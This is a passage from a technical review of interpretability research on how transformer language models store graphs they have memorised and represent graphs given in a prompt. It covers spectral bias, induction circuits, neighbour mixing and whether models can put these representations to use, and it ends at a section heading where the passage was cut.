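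Learning stops when CV is zero. V shrinks until it contains only a few smooth patterns over the graph, and C changes until it gives zero for exactly those patterns. They are close to the patterns behind the spectral embedding described earlier, which turns a ring into a circle. This preference for a graph's smoothest patterns is called spectral bias. C itself cannot become zero here, because that would require perfect predictions, and the network always gives a node some chance of following itself, which never happens in the data.

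Earlier explanations of spectral bias relied on vectors with too few dimensions, a penalty on large weights, or training on links several steps long. Here the vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the graphs had nodes, and training used only direct links, with no penalty. The network still used only two dimensions for the ring and the grid.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial proof of why this happens. Even a complete proof would not explain why a transformer stores the graph as geometry rather than as a lookup table, because the simple network can store it only as geometry. The transformers' vectors were also less tidy than the simple network's. The researchers conjecture that transformers store part of the graph as a lookup table, but they know of no clear way to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

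Similarly, according to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, simple word-vector models learn the strongest eigenvectors of a table of how often words occur together. But those models can summarise regularities in language, such as the order of the months. The geometry of the path-star graph is more surprising because its edges are arbitrary and contain no such regularities.

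Transformers can also use patterns with negative eigenvalues. For the path A-B-C-D, the pattern for −1.62 is roughly (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), which gives neighbours opposite signs. Using this pattern lowers the score for B following itself, but also moves neighbours further apart and nodes two steps from each other closer together. A graph stored this way could therefore have a high Dirichlet energy.

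Adding self-links such as "B B" to the training data makes this correction unnecessary. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added them, the ring's vectors became much smoother. They suggest this is why identity statements, which Ma and colleagues used against the reversal curse, also help with two-hop questions. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a simplified model that two-hop reasoning fails without identity statements, because the vectors of the entities involved stay nearly perpendicular. These statements may not be enough on more complex data, where *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small starting weights or a penalty on large weights restored much of the ability.

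### Chains without a geometry

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) report the strongest counter-evidence in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* They trained eight-layer transformers to name a node's successor in 60-node graphs, which the models did almost perfectly. They then used a rank correlation to test whether nodes more steps apart in the graph were also farther apart in the last layer. The correlation is 1 if both distances rank the pairs of nodes in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

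| Graph | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.04 |
| Graph with three links per node | 0.33 |
| Small-world graph | 0.63 |

The ring's score is not very informative, because even nodes arranged in a perfect circle would have a correlation of exactly zero. The ring's edges run in only one direction, so the node just behind any given node is 59 steps away, yet on a circle it would be as close as the node just ahead. The chain's score is more informative, because the researchers left out pairs with no route between them, so nodes on a straight line would have scored 1. They also report that chains and rings still did much worse than the last two graphs in the table when all edges ran both ways.

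Reddy and colleagues argue that the links of an irregular graph can be stored in fewer equivalent ways than those of a chain or ring, whose nodes are interchangeable for the task. This does not fit the path-star graph well, since its arms are interchangeable too. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring at different points in the model. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found their geometries in the node vectors before the first layer, while the scores above come from the last layer, where a representation has to indicate the next node. Different starting values or learning rates could also matter. These results do show that a model can learn every edge perfectly without forming a geometry.

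### Missing routes and reversed edges

Earlier studies of artificial graphs had found signs of both kinds of memory. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024), Khona and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through graphs of about 200 nodes. The node vectors reflected distances in the graph. But the training paths varied in length and overlapped with the test paths, so the models could have joined segments from the training paths.

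Wang and colleagues reached a more negative result in *ALPINE* (2024). They studied a task in which a model receives a start node and a target node and has to write a path between them. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of task. The model needs to know which nodes are adjacent and which targets are reachable from each node. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified one-layer transformer and found that it learns the adjacency matrix but only the reachable pairs that appear in its training paths. If it has seen one path from A to C and another from C to D, but none from A to D, it does not learn that D is reachable from A.

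This is how a lookup table would behave. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because the models in *ALPINE* were trained only on paths, while their own were also trained on individual edges.

To succeed on large path-star graphs, the transformers also had to be trained on each edge in both directions. When trained only on forward edges, they struggled to write paths in either direction. Those trained only on backward edges could trace a path from the leaf to the root on smaller graphs but could not choose the first step from the root. The reversal curse may therefore prevent language models from using such a geometry, or even from forming one.

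### Facts with several relations

A path-star graph has only one kind of link. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study labelled relations, as in a knowledge graph. They gave each of 4,096 subjects a random answer for each of up to 16 relations and trained a one-layer transformer to recall them. Each subject's vector became roughly a sum of vectors for its answers, and the feed-forward network picked out the answer for the relation being queried. With 16 relations, the model needed vectors with 128 dimensions if they were trained, but 512 if they stayed at their random starting values.

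The researchers then kept the rest of the network fixed, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated subject vectors that should contain the new answers. The network recalled many of the new facts without further training. It had therefore learned a general way to read facts from vectors, which a table of particular facts could not provide.

This differs from placing nodes by their distance in the graph. The vector for Marie Curie would contain Pierre and Warsaw, but it need not contain France, which lies at the end of a longer path. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model answering k-hop questions in one go needs either a feed-forward network that grows with the number of facts or vectors that can grow as fast as Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations. With ten relations and three hops, Rᵏ is 1,000. If the model writes down the intermediate answers, it needs only the one-step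 facts in each vector.

### False links and costly edits

When facts share dimensions, a network can confuse them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a transformer whose vectors were too short to hold all 16 relations. Between 78% and 84% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like naming Marie Curie's husband when asked for her birthplace. In a network of similar accuracy whose vectors were fixed at random, only 39% of errors were of this kind. A network could also infer links that don't exist if its geometry places unlinked nodes close together.

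Geometry can also make it harder to change a single fact. Suppose D's link moves from C to A, so that the path becomes D-A-B-C. In a lookup table, this means deleting one link and adding another. In the two-dimensional geometry, moving D alone cannot give the right inner products with A, B and C, so other nodes have to move as well.

Nishi and colleagues observed this kind of damage in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). They trained transformers on paths through artificial knowledge graphs whose links formed an overall shape, such as a ring, and the models' representations reproduced that shape. Editing one fact distorted the representations of other entities and sometimes destroyed the whole arrangement, an effect they call representation shattering. They found similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. This could help explain why the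 edits in Shi's tests damaged unrelated facts. But an edit to a lookup table can also damage unrelated facts if many facts share the same weights, so such damage does not prove that a model's memory is geometric.

### Indirect tests in pretrained models

Noroozizadeh and colleagues worked with meaningless symbols and small or medium-sized networks, and they do not know whether their findings extend to natural language, where a name can span several tokens and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Three studies from 2026 test related ideas in pretrained models, but none measures whether entities several links apart lie closer together than unconnected ones.

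For three models, Ravfogel and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia that the model had learned and trained linear maps to predict the first token of each answer from the model's representation of the subject. The maps ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of the facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The answers were easiest to predict about three quarters of the way through the layers. Much of any geometry in large models therefore probably forms while the model processes a name, unlike in the path-star experiment, where it was already in the token vectors.

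Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked whether such an arrangement helps a model learn. They took a relation that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then trained a model on statements such as "the emblem of Italy in an imaginary novel is a crab", without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would assign the crab to Munich.

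Across 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, the models did this much better when a linear probe could read the original relation before the new training. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92, and remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in text, and the size of the relation. If the representations of European places are already close together, a label learned for some of them can easily spread to the rest.

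This is good evidence that two facts a model recalls equally well can differ in how useful their storage is. The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the arrangement to test its effect. Each answer in the study had at least five subjects, which excludes one-to-one relations such as marriage.

The third study, *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned six models with one to eight billion weights on new facts from a biomedical and an academic knowledge graph. The models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required following two of them in a row. Copying the first entity's representation from one layer to another raised this to between 18% and 54% with the best choice of layers. So for some of the questions the models had missed, the information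 they needed was in the network but at the wrong layer.

Unlike the path-star transformers, these models did not practise following paths through the new facts. Dai and colleagues improved two-step answers by training the first entity's representation in a middle layer to resemble its representation in a later layer, which nearly doubled accuracy for one Qwen model. The models' failures may therefore come more from how they learned the facts than from a limit on what their weights can store.

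## How a graph given in the prompt appears in a model's representations

A model can also pick up a graph from its prompt. When Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the graph-tracing task, the words' average representations were arranged recognisably like the graph once the prompt was long enough. Park and colleagues suggest the model works out the graph and uses it to predict the next word. Others think the model just copies pairs of words it has already seen, and that the arrangement is a by-product of the copying.

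### Words on a grid

Most of the experiments use random walks on a four-by-four grid of words. Park and colleagues also tried a ring of 10 words and a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice of 30. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that point is 0.8. It would score 1 if it gave "bird" a probability of 1, so a model can reach high accuracy without having learned all of a word's neighbours.

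In the early layers, the words' ordinary meanings still affected their representations. For example, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring, but their representations were fairly close together in layer 6 and almost at opposite ends only by layer 26. This change was clearer with longer prompts. The grid appeared slightly distorted, wide in the middle and cramped at the edges. Two other Llama models and two of Google's Gemma models gave similar results.

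### Energy minimisation

Accuracy improved slowly at first, then much faster once the prompt reached a certain length. This turning point came later for larger graphs. The Dirichlet energy, which is low when linked words have similar representations, reached its minimum shortly before the turning point. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents the structure correctly before it can make valid predictions.

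One proposal is that the model carries out something like a search for the arrangement with the least energy. The formal hypothesis is only that the energy at each layer falls as the prompt gets longer. The measurements broadly support this, but many processes other than a search could lower the energy. Nobody has found a part of the model that performs such a search.

Park and colleagues also suggest why the improvement might be sudden. If the edges seen so far leave the graph in several pieces, the arrangements with the least energy show only which piece each word belongs to. The shape can appear only once most of the words are connected. The researchers compare this to percolation, a similar transition studied in physics, but call the analogy loose because the graphs are so small. The analogy fits the ring better than the grid, because the ring's prompt lists random pairs of neighbours,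 while the grid's prompt is a walk, and the words visited on a walk always form a single connected piece.

### A new order for the days of the week

Words that already have an order are a harder test. The days of the week, for example, already form a circle in a language model's representations. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it.

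The model's predictions followed the calendar at first. They soon stopped doing so, and the model gradually came to predict neighbours on the new ring as it saw more examples. But the calendar circle remained in the first two principal components, and the new links formed a star when drawn on it. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth components, where the energy also fell.

The model therefore performed well on the new ring even though the old order still dominated its representations. The new ring was not visible in the first two components, and accuracy alone would not have revealed that the old order was still there.

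### Memorisation baselines

A model could also do the task by remembering which words followed the current one earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues calculated how accurate a perfect copier would be if it needed to have seen the current word just once. For n words and a prompt of l tokens, assuming that each token is equally likely to be any of the words, its expected accuracy is

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

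With 50 words and 100 tokens, a copier that needs the word to have appeared at least once would reach 87% accuracy, and one that needs it to have appeared twice would reach 60%. On a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, Llama's accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, a pattern that neither copier would produce.

This rules out a copier that works perfectly after one or two examples, but not one that becomes more reliable with each repetition. On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, Llama generally did worse than both baselines. Doing worse than a perfect copier is not evidence that Llama does something more sophisticated than copying. Predicting links that a model has not seen would be better evidence.

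### Moving a word on the map

Park and colleagues also tested whether this layout of the representations affects the model's predictions. They took the representation of the last word in the prompt and replaced its first two or three principal components with the average values for another word. If these components act as coordinates, the model should then predict the other word's neighbours. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of those neighbours.

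| Change to the last word | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |

The components clearly matter, and the researchers describe the causal link as strong but incomplete. However, the same components also distinguish the words from one another. Giving "apple" the components of "sand" makes its representation more like the one for "sand", and a copying mechanism might then look up what had followed "sand" earlier in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses these components, but not that it uses them as positions on a map.

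### Induction circuits

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post for the ICLR 2026 blog track, argues that copying explains both the accuracy and the picture. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. At each position, a previous-token head copies information about the preceding word. An induction head then uses this information to attend to words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit makes "bird" a more likely prediction when "apple" appears again. On a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

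To find these heads, Arditi gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured where each of its 1,024 heads attended. Arditi then set the outputs of selected heads to zero and repeated the grid task with prompts of 1,400 tokens.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
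| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Lost |

Removing the two strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy to below 0.60, which is good evidence that the circuit accounts for much of the model's accuracy. In the third row, accuracy fell by more than half although the grid remained, which also counts against the idea that the model simply derives its predictions from the grid.

The fourth row does not clearly distinguish the two accounts. A model that worked out the whole grid would also need to know which words had appeared next to each other, and previous-token heads supply that information, so removing them could destroy the grid on either account. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the prompt grew longer, and 0.40 is about twice what random guessing among the 16 words would give. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 may explain the remaining accuracy,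 or some other process may.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, later tried the grid task on models trained by repeatedly duplicating their layers and on models trained to run the same layers more than once. On other tasks, both kinds relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did. For the grid, however, the researchers measured only accuracy and did not remove any heads, so their results do not help decide between the two accounts.

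### A ring from local averages

Copying alone would not arrange words in a grid. Arditi attributes the arrangement to the previous-token heads, which add information about each word to the representation of the next. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average representation of "apple" over many occurrences contains "apple" plus something like the average of its neighbours.

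This can be worked out exactly for a ring of ten words. Suppose each word i starts with a vector eᵢ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, so that the vectors contain no information about the ring. Then add to each vector the mean of its two neighbours:

vᵢ = eᵢ + ½eᵢ₋₁ + ½eᵢ₊₁

The squared length of each new vector is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. The vectors for neighbouring words i and i + 1 both contain eᵢ and eᵢ₊₁, each at full strength in one vector and half strength in the other, so their inner product is ½ + ½ = 1. The vectors for words two steps apart share only the component for the word between them, at half strength in each, so their inner product is ¼. Dividing by 1.5 gives the cosine similarities.

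| Steps apart | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 |

After this step, words on opposite sides of the ring are no further apart than words three steps apart. The vectors contain only local information, yet PCA draws the whole ring because of how the mixing step changes the variance of different patterns. If a pattern of numbers rises and falls k times around the ring, averaging neighbours multiplies it by cos(36° × k). The mixing step therefore multiplies it by 1 + cos(36° × k), and its variance by the square of that. The variance becomes 3.27 for k = 1, 1.71 for k = 2, 0.48 for k = 3, 0.04 for k = 4 and zero for k = 5.

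The two patterns with k = 1, a cosine and a sine, therefore become the first two principal components and place the words on a circle. They account for about 60% of the variation, compared with 22% for any two components before the mixing. The raw Dirichlet energy also halves, from 20 to 10, counting each edge once. So neither the circle nor the falling energy is enough to show that a model has inferred the whole graph.

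Arditi did the same with random vectors for the 16 words on the grid, and one mixing step was enough to make the grid visible. The model's individual representations also fit this account. Its representations of "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, while those of "math" after "egg" lay nearer to "egg".

The account can also accommodate the ring prompts, which Arditi did not test. If the pairs follow one another directly, the word before the first member of a pair is random. Over many pairs, these random words add roughly the same vector to each word's average representation, and PCA removes this shared vector by subtracting the mean.

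### Late appearance of the grid

Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Arditi acknowledges that neighbour mixing doesn't explain this delay. Park and colleagues used only the latest 50 tokens for all but the shortest prompts, so the delay isn't just a result of longer prompts providing more occurrences to average.

The mixing step is also much simpler than a real attention head, which transforms the previous word's representation and keeps only some of its dimensions before adding it. Later layers then process the result many more times.

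Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, describe what could happen over many layers. They assume that at each layer a word's representation becomes a combination of its old value, an average of its neighbours, and a part that is the same for every word:

new zₓ = a zₓ + b (average of x's neighbours) + c

The average gives more weight to words that appear more often. Each layer then repeats something like the mixing step. In the ring of ten words, a second round would raise the share of the first two components from 60% to 77%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 100%. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the smoothest patterns on the graph eventually dominate. The spectral embedding uses these same patterns to draw the graph.

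The theory explains two details of Park and colleagues' results. The edges of the grid look cramped because the walk visits central words more often, which gives them more weight in the averages. The energy falls without reaching zero because the irregular patterns fade while the smooth ones remain. Yang and colleagues found that total energy in Llama decreased across the layers while the energy of the two smoothest patterns increased.

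The theory also gives a possible reason for the delay. As the prompt grows, the representations of a given word settle towards a single vector, with an error of at most about 1/√k after k tokens, apart from slowly changing factors. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as many tokens. That would make the grid appear gradually, but the theory does not predict how many tokens Llama needs or explain why accuracy suddenly starts to improve faster. The proof also applies to an unlimited prompt and unlimited layers, while Llama has 32 layers.

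The proof also takes the attention patterns as given. Yang and colleagues report that over 72% of Llama's attention goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to its neighbours or to the first token of the prompt, as the theory assumes. But attention to the first token carries no information about the graph, and its share of the 72% can't be determined from the total.

The theory does not fit easily with Arditi's evidence either. It requires heads that spread their attention over a word's neighbours in proportion to how often each has appeared, whereas a previous-token head attends to only one of them. If the theory described the whole process, all late occurrences of "math" would have nearly the same representation, but in Arditi's plot of the last 200 tokens they still form separate clusters depending on the previous word.

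In another test of the theory, Yang and colleagues made 1% of the steps jump to a random word. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions no longer included any such jumps. The researchers had predicted this robustness, but a model that only copied each word's most frequent successor would also be unaffected by errors this rare.

### Removing the picture

The grid seems to be more than a by-product, because removing it from the model's representations lowers accuracy. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, combined the first two components from ten walks on the same grid into three directions and deleted those directions from the representations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect.

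Removing 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and also removing the three directions lowered it to 20%, about what random guessing would give. Ransome concludes that the model's accuracy depends mostly on the copying heads, which work partly by using the geometry.

This is plausible, but deleting random directions is a weak control. Three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so deleting them barely changes the vector. The grid's directions are among those that best distinguish the 16 words, so deleting them could also disrupt copying, which depends on identifying the word just read. A better control would delete directions that distinguish the words equally well but do not reflect their positions in the grid.

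Ransome also compared the directions in which the grid appeared. They were very similar when the words kept their positions, but barely related when the same words were rearranged. Neighbour mixing would produce this result, since it averages the vectors of each word's particular neighbours. If the model had a general-purpose space for maps, we would expect the same directions each time.

### Two graphs in one prompt

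Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested whether Llama was only copying or knew the whole graph. They placed the same 16 words on a grid and on a ring, and built prompts from 100-token segments, each a walk on one of the two. They report that when a prompt had equal shares of both, the grid and the ring appeared in separate, perpendicular subspaces of Llama's representations. They argue that a model that was only copying would produce a single blend of the two.

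Neighbour mixing can produce the same separation. Suppose the words A to J sit on two rings, one in alphabetical order and one that joins each word to the word three places further on (A-D-G-J-C-F-I-B-E-H and back to A). The previous word is a neighbour on the first ring 60% of the time and on the second 40% of the time. The words again start as perpendicular vectors, and mixing adds to each one 60% of the mean of its neighbours on the first ring and 40% of the mean of its neighbours on the second.

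This mixture contains only local information, but its first two principal components place the words in a circle in the order of the first ring, and the third and fourth place them in a circle in the order of the second. The first pair accounts for 43% of the variation and the second for 30%. The two circles lie in perpendicular planes simply because principal components are always perpendicular. The rings may separate less cleanly with real prompts, but seeing two graphs is not evidence against copying.

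Kowalyshyn and colleagues also did not measure how closely either subspace matches its graph. They list that as a next step.

Their second argument is based on how quickly Llama learned each graph. When a prompt contained only one of the graphs, Llama learned the ring sooner than the grid. They attribute this to a penalty for complexity, since listing the grid's 24 edges takes 96 bits and listing the ring's 16 takes 64. But with only two graphs, any tendency to learn the grid later will look like such a penalty. A model that only copied from the prompt might also learn the ring sooner, because over a long walk each edge of the ring appears one and a half times as often as each edge of the grid.

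The more of the prompt the ring took up, the later the grid's turning point came. The researchers say copying cannot explain this, but a prompt with more of the ring contains fewer examples of the grid to copy.

### Switching the model from one graph to the other

The interventions look like stronger evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used 200 pairs of prompts, each with one from the grid and one from the ring that ended with the same word. They ran the model on the ring prompt but, at one layer, replaced the last word's representation with the one from the grid prompt. An effect of 0 means the model's predictions favoured the ring's neighbours as much as they did without the replacement, and 1 means they favoured the grid's neighbours as much as they did after the grid prompt.

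The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The last figure is almost guaranteed, because hardly any computation remains between layer 30 and the prediction. The layer 16 figure is more informative because it shows that the last word's representation already contains much of what decides between the two graphs halfway through the model.

The researchers also looked at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. From layer 26 onwards, the replacement made the model favour these as well, which they regard as evidence against copying. But the inserted representation came from a grid prompt of 1,400 tokens, in which each edge would typically have appeared about 58 times. The induction heads could have copied the right neighbours into the representation before the researchers moved it. To exclude copying, the edges would have to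 be missing from both prompts.

A second intervention used the same vector for all prompts. This vector was the last word's average representation over 1,000 grid prompts minus its average over 1,000 ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to new ring prompts moved the model 45% of the way towards the grid, and subtracting it moved the model the other way. Random vectors of the same length and vectors calculated after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost no effect.

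One direction helps the model switch between graphs whatever the last word is, which a table of word pairs would not obviously do. But if the words kept their positions throughout, part of the effect could come from how often each word appears. A walk on the grid visits a corner half as often as a central square, while a walk on the ring visits every word equally often. A vector that only made the central words more likely and the corner words less likely would therefore favour the grid's neighbours on average. Shuffling the labels does not test this, because it also removes any difference in word frequency. The vector was much less effective at changing predictions for particular edges that the prompt had not shown, where knowledge of the whole graph would have been most useful.

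### Whether copying and inference run in parallel

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the whole graph operate side by side. The evidence for a separate process of inference is weak, because their results establish only that Llama carries and uses information about which graph it is on, and copying and neighbour mixing could supply most of that information. The head-removal experiments do not rule out their conclusion.

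Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, offer another argument against copying alone. They tested Gemma 2 27B on a six-by-six grid, using short walks that had not appeared earlier in the prompt. The model predicted these almost as well as walks that had appeared once before, so it does not need to have seen the whole walk. But the grid has only 60 edges, and each would typically appear about 17 times in a prompt of about 1,000 tokens. An induction circuit needs only the individual pairs, so it could still predict new walks made of familiar pairs.

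The same study also found a change in geometry that can be measured without pictures of the grid. As the prompt grew, the path from one token's representation to the next became straighter in the middle layers. Straighter paths correlated with higher scores for the correct neighbours (0.99 across five prompt lengths). Two quantities that both rise with prompt length usually correlate strongly, so this does not show that the straightening improves the predictions.

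Models can solve the grid task by copying alone, so Lepori and colleagues asked whether they can use these representations in other tasks. Without a new task, the clearest test would be to leave a few edges out of every prompt and see whether the model still predicts them. The graph would have to be regular enough for a reader to infer the missing edges. In a square grid, three sides of a small square suggest the fourth, but an arbitrary graph lacks this regularity.

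## Whether models use the graphs they represent

A model that used the hidden grid as a map could identify which word lies two steps below "apple", even if those two words never appeared near each other in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues found that models often failed tasks like this even when their representations resembled the graph. Some models from 2026 do much better when given worked examples on other graphs, though part of the improvement comes from ruling out wrong answers.

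### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and *inert* if it doesn't. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if it also plays such a role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

Suppose a model's representations come to resemble a grid as it reads a walk. If changing that arrangement changes the next word the model predicts, it is deployable for continuing the walk. A user might then ask which word lies two steps below "apple". The arrangement is flexibly deployable if changing it also affects the answer, and inert for that question if changing it has no effect.

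Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar split in how models represent tasks. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. A linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained from the representations of many tokens. The researchers then copied single representations into prompts that had no examples. Copying the representation of the colon just before the answer usually made the model perform the task, but copying those of most other formatting tokens did not do so reliably.

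However, a failed transfer does not prove that a representation is unused. On two counting tasks, copying the colon's representation restored less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples, although they had clearly learned from those examples.

### The same walk in two places

In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. As in Park and colleagues' work, the prompts contained walks for the grids and random pairs of neighbours for the lines. In one condition, the user's message contained the sequence and an instruction to predict the next word. In the other, the researchers put the sequence into the model's unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it.

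The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they continued a sequence in their own reply, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message. Their representations fitted the graph about equally well in both conditions and, if anything, slightly better when the sequence was in the user's message. Extending the prompts to 1,500 tokens did not help. A few tokens between the sequence and the answer were enough to cause the failure, although the geometry of the representations was intact.

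### Inferring a rule on a hidden grid

The second experiment uses a task the researchers call adaptive world modelling. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "two steps down", without stating the rule. Most prompts contain ten pairs. The model has to apply the rule to a new word.

For one-step rules, a model can do fairly well by picking at random from the words that appeared next to the given one. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The first word has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right, while the other 14 have two neighbours, so it is right half the time. The expected accuracy is (1 + 14 × ½)/15, or 53.3%. It is 52.1% on the longer line, 33.3% on the four-by-four grid and 31.2% on the five-by-five grid. All four models struggled with the task. Their best results on a grid were about 40%, for one-step and two-step rules on the four-by-four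 grid.

Lepori and colleagues calculate no such baseline for two-step rules, but ruling out the words already used and guessing among the rest would do almost as well as the models did. A four-by-four grid has only eight pairs of words two steps apart in a given direction, and no word belongs to more than one pair. The prompt's six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves three possible answers. Guessing among them would be right 33.3% of the time.

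The models did much better when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, with some scoring above 75% on the smaller grid. So they could often learn the rule once they knew the layout. The comparison slightly exaggerates how much having to infer the layout lowered their scores, because coordinates also reduce "two steps down" to adding two to a number.

The researchers also measured the energy of the words in the examples. It was higher than for the same words in the walk, so the grid had partly disappeared from the representations by the time the task required it. They did not test whether changing the representations changed the answers. Their definition of "inert" would require this test, because a representation could affect an answer without making it correct.

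### Reasoning models on hidden graphs

Models that reason in writing could in principle list each word's neighbours and assemble the grid step by step. Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash walks of 1,500 words for grids and 1,500 pairs for lines. Some of these models had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated the layout, the two Gemini models answered almost perfectly, so the rule and the question format did not cause their errors.

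The Gemini models could usually say that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid. This test was lenient, because a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) similarly reports that a language model described the structure of all seven simulated environments from unlabelled sequences of actions and observations, although the researchers judged the descriptions only qualitatively. Recognising the kind of structure is easier than finding a particular word's place in it. The reasoning models in Lepori and colleagues' study improved when the prompt gave the grid's dimensions and explained that the examples linked positions, but they still made errors.

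More reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when Lepori and colleagues limited its reasoning to 128 tokens, but Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. The researchers speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal representations instead of a faulty written analysis.

### Worked examples on other graphs

Newer models can do much better, even without written reasoning. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and an answer. The demonstrations used the same type of graph as the question but put the words in different positions, so a model could not copy an answer from them. Lepori and colleagues had tried a similar approach with three demonstrations,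 all with the words in the same positions, and saw little benefit.

Given 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with its reasoning turned off. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved. Demonstrations on other types of graph also helped the three smaller Qwen3 models on which the researchers tested them.

Demonstrations can also teach a model to eliminate words that already appeared in the examples. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys most of the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before, so much of their improvement must have come from elimination. The three larger commercial models did clearly worse after shuffling. When they chose one of the three words left after elimination, they were also right much more than a third of the time, which is the rate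 expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the commercial models combine links from the walk, because the researchers left out questions whose answer appeared exactly two words before or after the given word. But it does not show that the models use the whole grid. The correct word always shares a neighbour with the given word, and often neither of the other two candidates does, so a model can often choose correctly by finding that shared neighbour.

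The internal measurements come from open models. More demonstrations did not make the graph easier to read from the words in the walk, and the energy of those words hardly changed. But the energy of the words in the rule's examples fell, so the graph seemed to carry over better to the part of the prompt where the model had to use it. In one Qwen3 model, attention also shifted from the examples towards the walk.

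To test whether the Qwen3 models used the graph, the researchers repeatedly deleted the directions from which a probe could read it. They compared the damage with that from deleting random directions, scaled to change the representations by the same amount, which is a stricter control than Ransome used. In all 15 combinations of three models and five graphs, deleting the graph's directions did relatively more damage with 16 demonstrations than with none. The difference was statistically significant in 12.

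Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead models to use the graph more, but still only partially. The deletions may also have made the words harder to tell apart, as in Ransome's experiment. The evidence about internal states is therefore strongest for models that rely heavily on elimination, while the best evidence from answers comes from models whose internal states outsiders can't examine.

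### Copying, depth and task demands

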